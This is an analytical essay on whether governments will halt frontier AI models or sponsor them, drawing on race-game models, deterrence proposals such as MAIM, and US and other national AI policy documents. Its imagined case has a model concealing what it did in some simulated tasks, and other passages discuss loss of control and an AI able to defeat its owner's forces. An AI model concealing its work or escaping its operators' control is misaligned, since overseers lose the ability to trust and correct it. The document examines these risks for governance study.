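# Governments as promoters of frontier AI rather than restrainers

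## The claim that governments will promote frontier AI rather than stop it

Frontier models are the AI systems at or near the highest general capability of their time. Companies build most of them, chiefly in the United States and China. A government can regulate these companies by setting safety rules, requiring tests or forbidding a release. It can also sponsor them with money, land, permits, electricity or political backing, and buy the finished systems for its armed forces and ministries. These roles usually coexist, but they conflict when a model looks dangerous and the government that would have to stop it has also paid for it or plans to use it.

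Campaigners for AI safety have often hoped that a government which understood the danger would step in. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, tells them to expect the reverse. Once officials in Washington believe that AI is supremely powerful, they will do what they have done with every powerful new technology of the past century and develop it for military purposes. The campaigners would then have moved the same research, and probably the same researchers, out of companies and into military labs. Landau-Taylor offers this as a generalisation from history and does not go through the cases. (Nor does Landau-Taylor see any reason to expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, any time soon.) The reasoning behind the prediction takes some assembling. It comes to four premises:

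1. Leading states see frontier AI as a source of military power, growth and standing.
2. They therefore fund it, buy it and seek shares in it.
3. Each such commitment raises the cost to them of stopping it.
4. Warnings of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, will be uncertain and disputed.

The argument is that if all four hold, a government will not halt a model that would give it a clear lead over its main competitor unless the evidence of danger is overwhelming.

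### The premises, and a gap between them and the conclusion

No authority stands above states, so each guards its power relative to the others, and AI directly affects that power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI agents can do the work of skilled staff, so a country with more AI chips effectively has more workers. A superintelligent system would also speed up every kind of military invention at once. In the extreme case, it could give a state what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that the United States could get such a lead over China in a useful timeframe, and notes that it failed to impose its will even on Vietnam and Afghanistan.

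The doubt is reasonable, but the premise is about what officials believe. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever the human mind can. Evidence about Beijing is thinner. In early 2025, Mateusz found that the Communist Party wanted China to lead in AI, cared mostly about particular applications, and had no stated position on seeking a decisive advantage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists prestige, security, sovereignty and prosperity among the things a state would fear losing to another state's national AI project. States with no frontier developer of their own also have a motive to acquire one, because depending on foreign-controlled models to defend critical infrastructure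 would be a serious security exposure, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the US government may seek more control over AI development as it recognises the security implications, without literally nationalising it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt, expects greater government involvement. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats light regulation as unstable because governments will get involved as AI becomes strategically important. One of its four scenarios is a US National Project that races to control AI development worldwide.

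The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A government's stake is whatever it would itself lose, in money, capability or standing, by stopping a model. In *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, Barnett (2026) expects the most visible losses from restraint to grow as AI works its way into the economy, the armed forces and daily life, while investors build data centres on the assumption that progress will continue. Barnett rates this dependence as difficult to reverse. However, the premise is much weaker for an unreleased model than for one in service, because nobody depends on the unreleased model yet. Barnett's own scheme for restraint makes use of this difference by forbidding training runs above a set amount of computing while letting existing models go on working. A government that stops the next model under such a scheme gives up a hoped-for advantage and some money already spent,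 but keeps the tools its staff rely on.

Barnett expects disagreement about how much risk a dangerous model would carry, and notes that nobody knows how to measure whether a system is capable enough to set off catastrophic AI development by itself. Some people hope that an accident will settle the matter. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, such an accident would have to come early enough, strike people as vivid, sudden and surprising, trace clearly to AI, and turn people against further development. The military examples fit this last condition poorly, because a general who watches new software let one drone beat ten will want the software. Cyberattacks have a similar problem, because the natural response is to buy AI for defence.

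After COVID-19 killed millions, governments still did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more lethal or contagious, even though few people had a financial stake in it. An older essay, *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, uses this case to question whether governments would do better with AI, where the financial stakes are enormous. Readers replied that COVID is one case, and that states have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and destroyed most of their chemical weapons. Another reader recalled a finding that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. If that is right, most of these successes are poor guides to AI, which many people do want.

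Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also depends on an assumption about the burden of proof. Disputed evidence keeps a model from being stopped only if officials let models go ahead by default. Aircraft and medicine regulators instead require the maker to show that its product is safe, so doubt counts against approval. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, wants the same for AI, with a neutral third party certifying each dangerous step before a company may take it. Under such a law, disagreement among testers would automatically stop a model unless the government changed the law or granted an exemption, which it would have to do openly.

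### What counts as stopping a model

A halt is a government act that stops a model's development or all use of it. An access restriction limits who may use a model while development and some use continue. A delay postpones a release or a training run but leaves the project otherwise intact. (MIRI uses the capitalized "Halt" to mean a worldwide moratorium that lasts until the field has justified confidence that it can proceed without catastrophe.) These are easy to confuse in news reports. In June 2026, the Trump administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two models. That order was an access restriction, although Anthropic responded by taking both models offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

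Denying AI to others is different from restraining one's own developers, so a long record of export controls is not evidence that a government would restrain a company at home. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping AI chips from rogue actors and deterring rivals' most destabilising projects with the threat of sabotage, but they also urge states to make their own chips and adopt AI-enabled weapons. These recommendations are compatible because a state that wants to lead has reason to slow the others. *AI regulation is unsafe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of nuclear technology, which governments strictly regulated in civilian hands while they raced each other to build bombs.

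The reason a government halts a model matters as much as the halt itself. If the worry is misuse, such as criminals using a model to break into banks, the government can bar the criminals, vet the customers, and keep the model for its own hackers, who may want it all the more because it is good at hacking. Restricting who uses the model does not solve misalignment. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that misalignment can emerge from training without any adversary and may grow worse as systems become more capable. A misaligned model is therefore a hazard even when only trusted users, including the state, have access to it. Misuse is also easier to prove, since a tester can demonstrate the break-in. A government that halts a model over hacking has shown that it has the legal power and the will to do so. It is unclear whether it would also halt a model whose danger is disputed and which no vetting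 of users can make safe.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who predict that governments will not stop AI may mean different things. Some mean only that governments mostly promote it, which is consistent with governments occasionally halting a model. Evidence against this claim would be a sustained pattern, in the United States or China, of officials giving up money and capability to hold frontier models back, for example by refusing permits and power on safety grounds or by running a licensing system that regularly rejects models.

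It is a bolder thing to say that no government will halt alone while a rival continues. One clear case would refute this, namely a government that stops its own country's leading model over misalignment with no agreement in place and the rival's programme still running. Plenty of people who want a halt half accept the prediction. Barnett writes that a state which slows down unilaterally risks falling behind, and concludes that lasting restraint needs international verification. (Whether rivalry really forces both sides to race depends on the payoffs, which is the business of formal race models.)

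Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where the front-runner spends its head start on safety work and stays in front, from dropping out of the race, where it lets others pass. A rival-beating model creates a lead that a government could burn. It is therefore the model a state would least like to stop, but also the one it can pause with the least risk of falling behind. A three-month halt by a state with a year's lead would contradict the prediction as worded, but only a halt that let the rival catch up would show a government accepting the loss the argument is about.

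The strongest version of the claim is that governments will never halt frontier AI, whatever the evidence and even if their rivals stop too. A single halt, or a single treaty that actually stopped frontier training, would disprove it. The absence of halts so far supports it only weakly, because a government that has not yet seen strong evidence of misalignment has not had occasion to refuse to halt. The four premises do not support this version, since their conclusion makes an exception for overwhelming evidence. That exception lets a defender reply after any halt that the evidence must have been overwhelming, so the threshold should be fixed beforehand. A halt should count against the argument if a government orders it while competent testers still disagree, but not if a model has already visibly escaped its operators' control.

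### The case for expecting restraint

The opposing view starts from the same self-interest, since no state wants a system it cannot control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state which loses control of its AI endangers the security of every state, including its own. *AI regulation is unsafe* replies in effect that governments ignore harms which fall mostly abroad or after the next election, as they have with climate change and public debt. The analogy is imperfect because a misaligned model inside a defence ministry would endanger that ministry first, possibly within the current term of office. Whether governments restrain frontier AI depends largely on whether officials come to see the danger that way.

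The view also draws the opposite conclusion from the third premise, since the money and contracts that tie a government to a developer also give the government information about the developer and power over it. A customer can demand test results, write safety terms into the contract and switch suppliers. Barnett warns that without some such information, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* suggests that this oversight might be informal. A couple of officials could visit each leading company and ask to follow its progress, with broad laws on exporting militarily useful technology to fall back on if anyone refused. The essay predicts that national security staff will understand the stakes before politicians do. It also reports encounters with people certain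 that government will step in too late to matter and with others equally certain of the opposite.

There is also some evidence that governments are willing to restrain AI. A reader who objected to *AI regulation is unsafe* pointed out that President Biden's commerce secretary had picked Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, for a senior post at the government's AI safety institute. The same reader noted that a government can restrict companies while spending heavily on military AI. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes agonising rounds of negotiation before the US administration accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, which it did because filters made the model refuse dangerous requests. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* finds a surprisingly varied record of states holding back even strategically promising technologies, and suggests that observers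 probably undercount such cases because undeployed technologies are hard to study.

These points show that governments can control AI developers and often want to, but they are weaker evidence that a government would use that control to stop frontier AI. Leicht's example concerns misuse, and the essay on AGI control itself predicts that governments will pursue AGI while keeping it from others. Carlsmith answers that political will might change dramatically as AI transforms daily life and evidence of danger accumulates, and that countries have made efforts on the scale of the Second World War when they thought survival required it. That is possible, but it comes close to conceding that the evidence would first have to be overwhelming.

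### An imagined case

Suppose an American company finishes training a model that plans military operations and does AI research far better than any other, and intelligence agencies estimate that the best Chinese model is nine months behind. The company's testers find nothing alarming. A government institute finds that the model concealed what it had done in a small share of simulated jobs. An outside laboratory repeats the tests and sees the concealment only in the most realistic simulations. Experts disagree about whether the model was deliberately deceitful or the design of the test was to blame.

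The defence department sees nine months of superiority. Its staff use the company's previous model every day, and the government has leased the company land and sped up its power supply. A halt would force officials who vouched for those deals to disown them, and any of them can truthfully object that the experts disagree. Barnett points out that nobody knows how to verify the deletion of a trained model, so China could not be sure that the Americans had deleted theirs and would have little reason to slow down. Officials who reason like this would order a delay of a few weeks, commission more tests, and then let vetted agencies use the model under monitoring.

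Someone who disagrees would argue from the same facts that the government would stop the model. The nine-month lead leaves time for a halt. The government learns of the concealment early because it works closely with the company, and a commander would be very reluctant to rely on a targeting system whose model hides its work. On this reading, officials would keep the model switched off for half a year, pay for a serious investigation, and still be ahead of China.

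Both readings allow for the opening delay, so it is almost no evidence for either. Stronger evidence comes later, when the second round of tests has also come back mixed and the lead is down to a month or two. If the government still keeps the model off then, while the Chinese programme is running and the government's own experts are split, the argument from the four premises has failed in the case it was meant for.

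## Formal models of when a state would stop

In the imagined case, the American government could halt its model for roughly as long as its lead lasted without falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a version of this trade-off with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. The paper is about teams of developers, but the reasoning carries over to states.

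### How much safety a lead can buy

Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

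Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the follower, the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where s is the chance that the leader's AI works and 1 − e is the value the follower puts on that outcome. The follower therefore holds back as long as s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is D/e, or total safety if D is at least as large as e.

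With a lead of 0.2, lowering e from 1 to 0.25 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 20%.

Under the same payoffs, a leader that insisted on total safety would lose to its follower, which would win with safety just under 0.8. At e = 0.25, the leader's payoff would drop from 0.8 to 0.6, while the chance of disaster would stay at about 20%. At e = 1, restraint would cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 20%, but the leader's payoff would drop from 0.2 to zero because it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster. A government with that attitude would keep cutting corners on safety even where stopping would make everyone much safer.

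Armstrong and colleagues also find that information about capabilities tends to make the race more dangerous. Take two teams at full enmity whose capabilities could lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The paper's formulas put the chance of disaster at zero if nobody knows any team's capability, a third if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if everyone knows everything, since teams that find themselves nearly level skimp on safety to get ahead. Full information can be safer than private information, however, when capability matters little and enmity is low. The general result is a problem for governments, whose intelligence agencies try to find out exactly how far ahead or behind they are. More teams usually increase the danger too. With five fully informed teams instead of two, the chance of disaster rises from about 42% to 67%. But if teams know only their own capability, and capability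 matters a good deal, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

The teams in this model have no option to stop. One of them always builds the AI, and s measures only how carefully it does so. The result therefore applies to what Carlsmith calls burning a lead, and has little bearing on an actual halt.

### Waiting, and paying the laggard to wait

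In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces a state's payoff by e, which is always less than 1. A state that masters the technology completely can use it without risk.

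In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3. If deploying the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster, both states deploy it at every stage. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits until it has caught up. Above 20%, the leader can wait too, because it expects that a laggard that caught up would deploy only the cautious version. So a leader may hold back without a treaty, provided it trusts its rival to be careful later. When enmity is raised to 0.6, the leader keeps deploying the weaker version even as the risk of the powerful one approaches 50%. These results are best cases, because the calculation picks the least dangerous of the stable outcomes.

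In this example, safety research that reduced the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16% could raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states would then use it. Another of their results conflicts with *Racing to the Precipice*, where a bigger lead always allows more caution. A hostile laggard whose inferior technology has a decent chance of working may gamble on it while behind and become more careful once it catches up. A government that halted long enough for such a rival to catch up would lose its lead, but it could make the rival less reckless.

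In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) show that sharing technology works better than cash for persuading a laggard to stay out of the race. Cash fails because the leader has no reason to keep paying once it is far enough ahead, and the laggard, expecting this, refuses the deal. Under a sharing deal, the leader passes on one older discovery for each new one it makes, and the laggard does no research of its own. If either side cheats, both go back to racing, and the laggard's threat to do so is credible because the shared knowledge has kept it close enough to compete.

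Whether the leader and the laggard can agree depends on the gap between them. If everyday advances in AI bring small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept a deal or give up. If everyday advances are more valuable and the final prize is large, agreement requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In the paper's worked example, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, while at a gap of two both sides accept the deal. At three or more, the leader refuses because it expects to win anyway. If everyday advances are valuable enough, no gap allows an agreement.

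The bargain is inspired by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other states with civilian reactors in return for a promise not to build bombs. It shares the treaty's limitation that only the laggard stops. The leader still goes on to build the transformative system, with less pressure to hurry. Export controls on AI chips are nearly the opposite of this policy.

### When winning threatens the winner

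In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing to build superintelligence using the same two assumptions that support the case for it. They grant that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first. If so, they argue, a state that races puts itself in danger at every stage.

The danger begins before the system exists. A project that might disarm a rival's nuclear forces gives that rival a reason to attack data centres and chip factories while it still can. Secrecy is unlikely to help, given how much building and electricity the project needs. If spies steal the research, the rival keeps up, and if they fail, it has more reason to attack. Then there is the problem of control. An advantage is decisive only if capabilities jump too fast for anyone to catch up, which leaves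 very little time to work out how to control the system, and an AI that can defeat every other army can defeat its owner's too. Even a controlled system would let the few people in charge of it overpower the rest of their own government. (This last danger falls on the constitution. A president who expected to be one of those few people might not count it as a loss.)

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a trust dilemma, though people often assume it is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other also shows restraint, and races only out of fear that the other will. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a race. If one state races alone, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint then has the higher expected payoff for any state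 that sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will hold back, so even far from perfect inspections could work. But this result depends on the high payoff for mutual restraint. If that payoff were 1.5, a state would do better by racing even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

In the paper's own example of a state deciding alone, however, the state goes ahead. The United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds off, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about survival would therefore go ahead, and would hold off only if it thought China's chance was below 10%. The paper makes a good case for an agreement but gives little reason to expect a state to stop without one.

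Two newer models differ on whether a bigger catastrophe would change this. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses and takes every precaution. The harm from a catastrophe can be many times the value of winning. When it is great enough, both states pause, and each would pause even if the other raced. When it is smaller, the outcome depends on how far ahead the front-runner is and how much the winner gains. The two may face a trust dilemma, the front-runner may pause while the laggard races, or both may race, most often when they are nearly level.

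Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision once a race is under way. In a simplified example, suppose the first state to deploy has an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which every state loses 1,000. That state can expect 80 − 200 = −120. The state that comes second gets no prize but shares the catastrophe, so it can expect −200. Going first is better by 80, and would still be if the loss were 10,000, because both states face the same expected loss from the catastrophe. Tan infers that smaller disasters would not slow the race either, because they leave the prize intact, and recommends making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for it, or sharing the prize so that coming second is less bad.

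The models differ on what waiting achieves. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a front-runner that pauses may still win, and then deploys a safe system instead of a risky one. Tan assumes that if one state waits, its rival will deploy with the same chance of ruin, so waiting prevents nothing. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose before the race begins, and restraint can hold if the harm from misalignment would exceed the gain from going first. For a government with an AI system that beats its rivals, much therefore depends on the length of its lead. A year would give it time to make the system safer before the rival catches up, while a month would leave it close to the position Tan describes.

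### Stopping because a rival would sabotage the project

Hendrycks and colleagues expect restraint to come from a state's rivals rather than from its fear of its own model. They think a state might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to lose the race. They describe a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect others to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by repeating the central claim that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent superiority.

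Sabotage lowers the value of continuing. If a finished model would be worth 100 to a government, and the rival has a 70% chance of wrecking the project first, continuing is worth at most 30, even before counting the danger of war. A model that would beat the rival is the most likely to provoke an attack, so deterrence applies where a government has the least motive of its own to stop. But deterrence has little to do with misalignment, since rivals would threaten even a perfectly safe model if it promised dominance, and might ignore a misaligned one that did not. It is also unclear whether the threat makes anyone safer, because Katzke and Futerman think an attack on a rival's data centres could start a war.

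*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions how long the threat of sabotage would stay credible, since AI may improve surveillance and computer security enough to defeat covert attempts. Deterrence would then depend on threatening to hit data centres with missiles, which is dangerously unstable. A government invested in its national champion, the company it favours as the country's representative in the industry, has every reason to make sabotage harder, because it can then protect the project instead of stopping it. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, deterrence also requires a stage of AI progress that outsiders can detect and at which they can still step in before anyone builds a system smarter than humans.

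### Risking disaster for the sake of growth

A state with no rivals might still gamble on AI to become richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models how large a gamble would be worth taking. In the simplest version, each year of running AI raises consumption by a rate g and carries a chance δ of ending humanity. Another year is worthwhile as long as δ × v is no greater than g, where v is the value of a year of life divided by average annual consumption. In the United States v is about 6, since economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000.

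As people grow richer, v rises, because another car or holiday adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. The time to stop is when v reaches g/δ. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, that means running the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and at γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

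At γ = 1, society should run the AI for 40 years. People end up 55 times richer if they survive, and the cumulative chance of extinction is one in three. At γ = 2, society should stop the AI after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, and society should never switch the AI on.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which all the danger comes at the moment of adoption. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

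| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Immediate infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much wealth can improve anyone's life. Longer lives can justify a larger risk, because the years gained offset the years put at risk. If AI cut the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, a one in four chance of extinction would be acceptable.

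Jones calls the yearly risk rates completely made up, so the model is useful mainly for showing how the answer changes with γ and mortality. It also assumes a single planner who weighs everyone's welfare and has no rivals, contracts or elections. Real governments differ from this planner in ways that mostly favour going ahead. If γ is 2 or more, growth alone would not justify a government's decision to accept a 10% risk of extinction. The government would have to expect large gains in health, or be acting out of rivalry or its own stake.

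A state can also spend money to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on this is worthwhile in most scenarios, even with no weight given to future generations. Such spending is also a reason to delay a model if the risk falls while the model is delayed.

### An illustrative rule for halting

The inequality below puts these considerations together. It is an illustration, not a result from any of the papers. A sponsor acting alone halts a model if

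(p − p′) × L > B + S + q × R

- p is the chance of catastrophe if the model goes ahead, and p′ the chance if the sponsor halts it, which is above zero because a rival may build something similar.
- L is what the sponsor's country would lose in a catastrophe.
- B is the benefit the country gives up, such as growth, medicine and military strength.
- S is the government's own stake in money, capability and standing, apart from anything already in B.
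- q is the chance that the rival takes the lead as a result, and R is the harm this would do to the sponsor.

Let L be 1,000, p 10%, p′ 4%, B 20, S 10, q one half and R 40. The harm avoided by halting is then 60 and the loss from halting is 50, so the government halts. If it decides that the rival will probably build an equally dangerous model, and raises p′ to 7%, the harm avoided falls to 30 and it continues. When p′ equals p, the harm avoided is zero however large L is, which is Tan's result. If the rival agrees to stop and can prove it, p′ and q both fall to zero, so the harm avoided rises to 100 and the loss from halting falls to 30.

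The stake matters less in this calculation than the third premise might suggest. Doubling S from 10 to 20 raises the p at which the government would halt only from 9% to 10%. The stake matters more if officials imagine a disaster they could contain. With L at 200, the same doubling raises the required difference between p and p′ from 25 percentage points to 30. A stake may do more harm by affecting how officials judge the evidence. In the original example, an official who had vouched for the project and read mixed test results as a risk of 8% instead of 10% would continue the project instead of halting it.

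Nobody can measure p or p′. No state has ever built a superintelligent system, so Roussel and colleagues have no past cases to count and take their 15% from surveys of researchers. L and R are no easier to measure, because that would require putting extinction and subjection to a rival in the same units as lost growth. Intelligence agencies can guess at q, and economists can forecast part of B. The money in S is the only quantity anyone can look up, in budgets and contracts.

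## What governments say they want from AI: security, growth and prestige

Governments rarely put figures on what they would lose by stopping a model, but they describe those losses at length in plans, orders and speeches. The motives they give matter because each makes a different kind of restraint difficult. A government that mainly wants security will find it hardest to stop the model that puts it ahead of its rival. If it mainly wants growth, it has more to lose from rules that slow the whole industry than from the loss of one model. If it wants prestige, it may mind a public halt more than a quiet delay.

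### Security and the language of the race

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. They proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

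The recommendation covers funding and priority but not when the programme should stop. By contrast, Hastings-Woodhouse, who designed safety features for a centralised AGI project, would have Congress give a board of technical experts binding power to refuse a new training run. The project would also set in advance the risk levels at which work must halt. The Commission only advises Congress, so this omission is not a government policy against stopping, but the recommendation does show what a bipartisan group of China specialists thought most worth asking for.

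Axios (2025) asked two of the commissioners about the danger of losing control of AGI. Michael Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way, but answered mainly by comparing governments: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." That comparison doesn't address the danger, because it matters much less which government paid for a system if nobody can control it.

Kuiken had also told fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to notice. This is sensible advice for a planner, but a government that follows it will find it very difficult to deliberately use up a lead. Officials who always suspect that the rival is closer than it looks will never feel that they are nine months ahead.

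*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, uses the same language. It opens by describing a race for "global dominance" and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set world standards and reap economic and military benefits. The plan tells the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively" and to arrange priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. It also says that once the Defense Department has automated a workflow, it should move that workflow to AI permanently, as quickly as practicable. Following this instruction would produce the dependence that Barnett considers hard to reverse.

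The plan also has more about dangerous models than its reputation suggests. The White House admits that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and proposes a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. It also asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to assess how useful frontier models are for carrying out cyberattacks and making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

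But the reasons the plan gives are mostly about use and rivalry. It treats unpredictable models as a problem because they are hard to use in defence. It supports testing American models partly because their dangerous capabilities show what adversaries will soon have. The plan sets no threshold, licence requirement or procedure for a halt if a test result is bad. The White House wrote that the decision on whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer".

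### Growth, and the rules that might slow it

Vice President Vance argued bluntly for growth at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but "by building" power plants and chip factories, Vance said in remarks reported by The Washington Times (2025). Vance also said that a new industrial revolution would "never come to pass if overregulation deters innovators" from taking risks, according to VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*. Vance added that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window", a qualification that most accounts left out but that *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes. More than 60 countries signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

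Vance's argument is about rules for all developers and applies less well to halting one model. Most of the growth governments hope for would come from many models over many years, and a country that halts its newest model still has the older ones. Someone who cared only about growth might prefer a single six-month halt to a licensing system that added six months to every release. However, investors may see the first halt as a sign that more will follow.

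In the Action Plan, the White House promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". It wants to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws, though it says Washington should not interfere with "prudent" laws. Five months later, President Trump went further in an order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

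A president cannot repeal a state's laws, so the order works indirectly. It tells the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to publish a list of onerous ones. States on the list lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Agencies must also consider limiting other grants to states that pass no such laws or agree not to enforce them. Two White House advisers are to draft a federal statute overriding state laws that conflict with the policy. The draft must not override state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. Laws about catastrophic risk are not among these exemptions, although officials may add other topics.

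The order is good evidence that the administration will work to remove rules, but it tells us little about how the administration would handle dangerous models, because it does not mention them. The only state law that Trump criticises by name is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. The order could still matter for a halt, because if a federal standard displaced state safety laws, only the federal government could order a halt in the United States.

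Other governments make similar promises. Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 is mostly about growth. When ministers launched it, they cited an estimate that AI could be worth up to £47 billion a year and said that Britain should be an AI maker, not an AI taker. In April 2025, the European Commission said it wanted the EU to become a global leader in AI, and China has had a similar goal since 2017. These governments cannot all lead, so at least some of their aims are unrealistic or not meant literally.

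### Prestige and how to recognise it

Prestige is standing in the eyes of others, and it is separate from usefulness. For example, a secret weapon may be extremely useful but bring no prestige.

In *The Price of Prestige* (2018), Lilach Gilady extends the economist Thorstein Veblen's idea of conspicuous consumption from the rich to states. Some governments buy aircraft carriers poorly suited to their defence needs, or pay for spectacular science, because everyone can see the expense and few can match it. A cheaper substitute that did the same job would not bring the same prestige.

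Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon give a less dismissive account of prestige in *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean* (2018), which compares the Apollo programme with the treasure fleets of Ming China. They argue that a leading power benefits when others accept its rank, so it spends heavily on display when that rank is in doubt. President Kennedy's criteria for choosing a space programme suggest that he was seeking prestige more than science or defence. In April 1961, a week after the Soviet Union put the first human in space, he asked Vice President Johnson whether there was a programme that promised dramatic results and that the United States could win.

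Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) adds a similar explanation to the usual ones, foreign threats and domestic politics. In Sagan's norms model, whose main example is France, leaders want the bomb because they believe a modern great power has one, much as it has an airline and an Olympic team. Norms can also come to discourage nuclear weapons. Sagan thinks Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil partly because, by the 1990s, keeping them would have associated it with rogue states.

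One way to tell whether a government wants AI for security or prestige is to ask whether it would accept a cheaper substitute that works just as well and is just as safe from foreign interference, but earns it no credit because it is secret or carries another country's name. The government would accept the substitute if it wanted security and refuse it if it wanted prestige.

It is hard to tell whether a government backs domestic AI for prestige or for security, because a foreign supplier may cut off access or look at the data. Open-weight models remove much of this problem, since anyone can run them on their own machines and the supplier cannot switch off a downloaded copy. There is clearer evidence of a prestige motive when a state could run a strong foreign open-weight model on its own servers but pays a domestic company for a weaker one. Even then, the state may want the jobs and the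 engineers, or may fear a hidden backdoor.

Governments and their suppliers often use the phrase "sovereign AI", which covers both motives. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, the French developer Mistral defines it as AI where the customer keeps its data in-house, can adapt the models, has private computing capacity and can audit the finished system. This definition does not depend on the supplier's nationality, so a ministry in Riyadh could get sovereign AI from a company in Paris. A government that wants sovereign AI for these reasons therefore passes the test for security.

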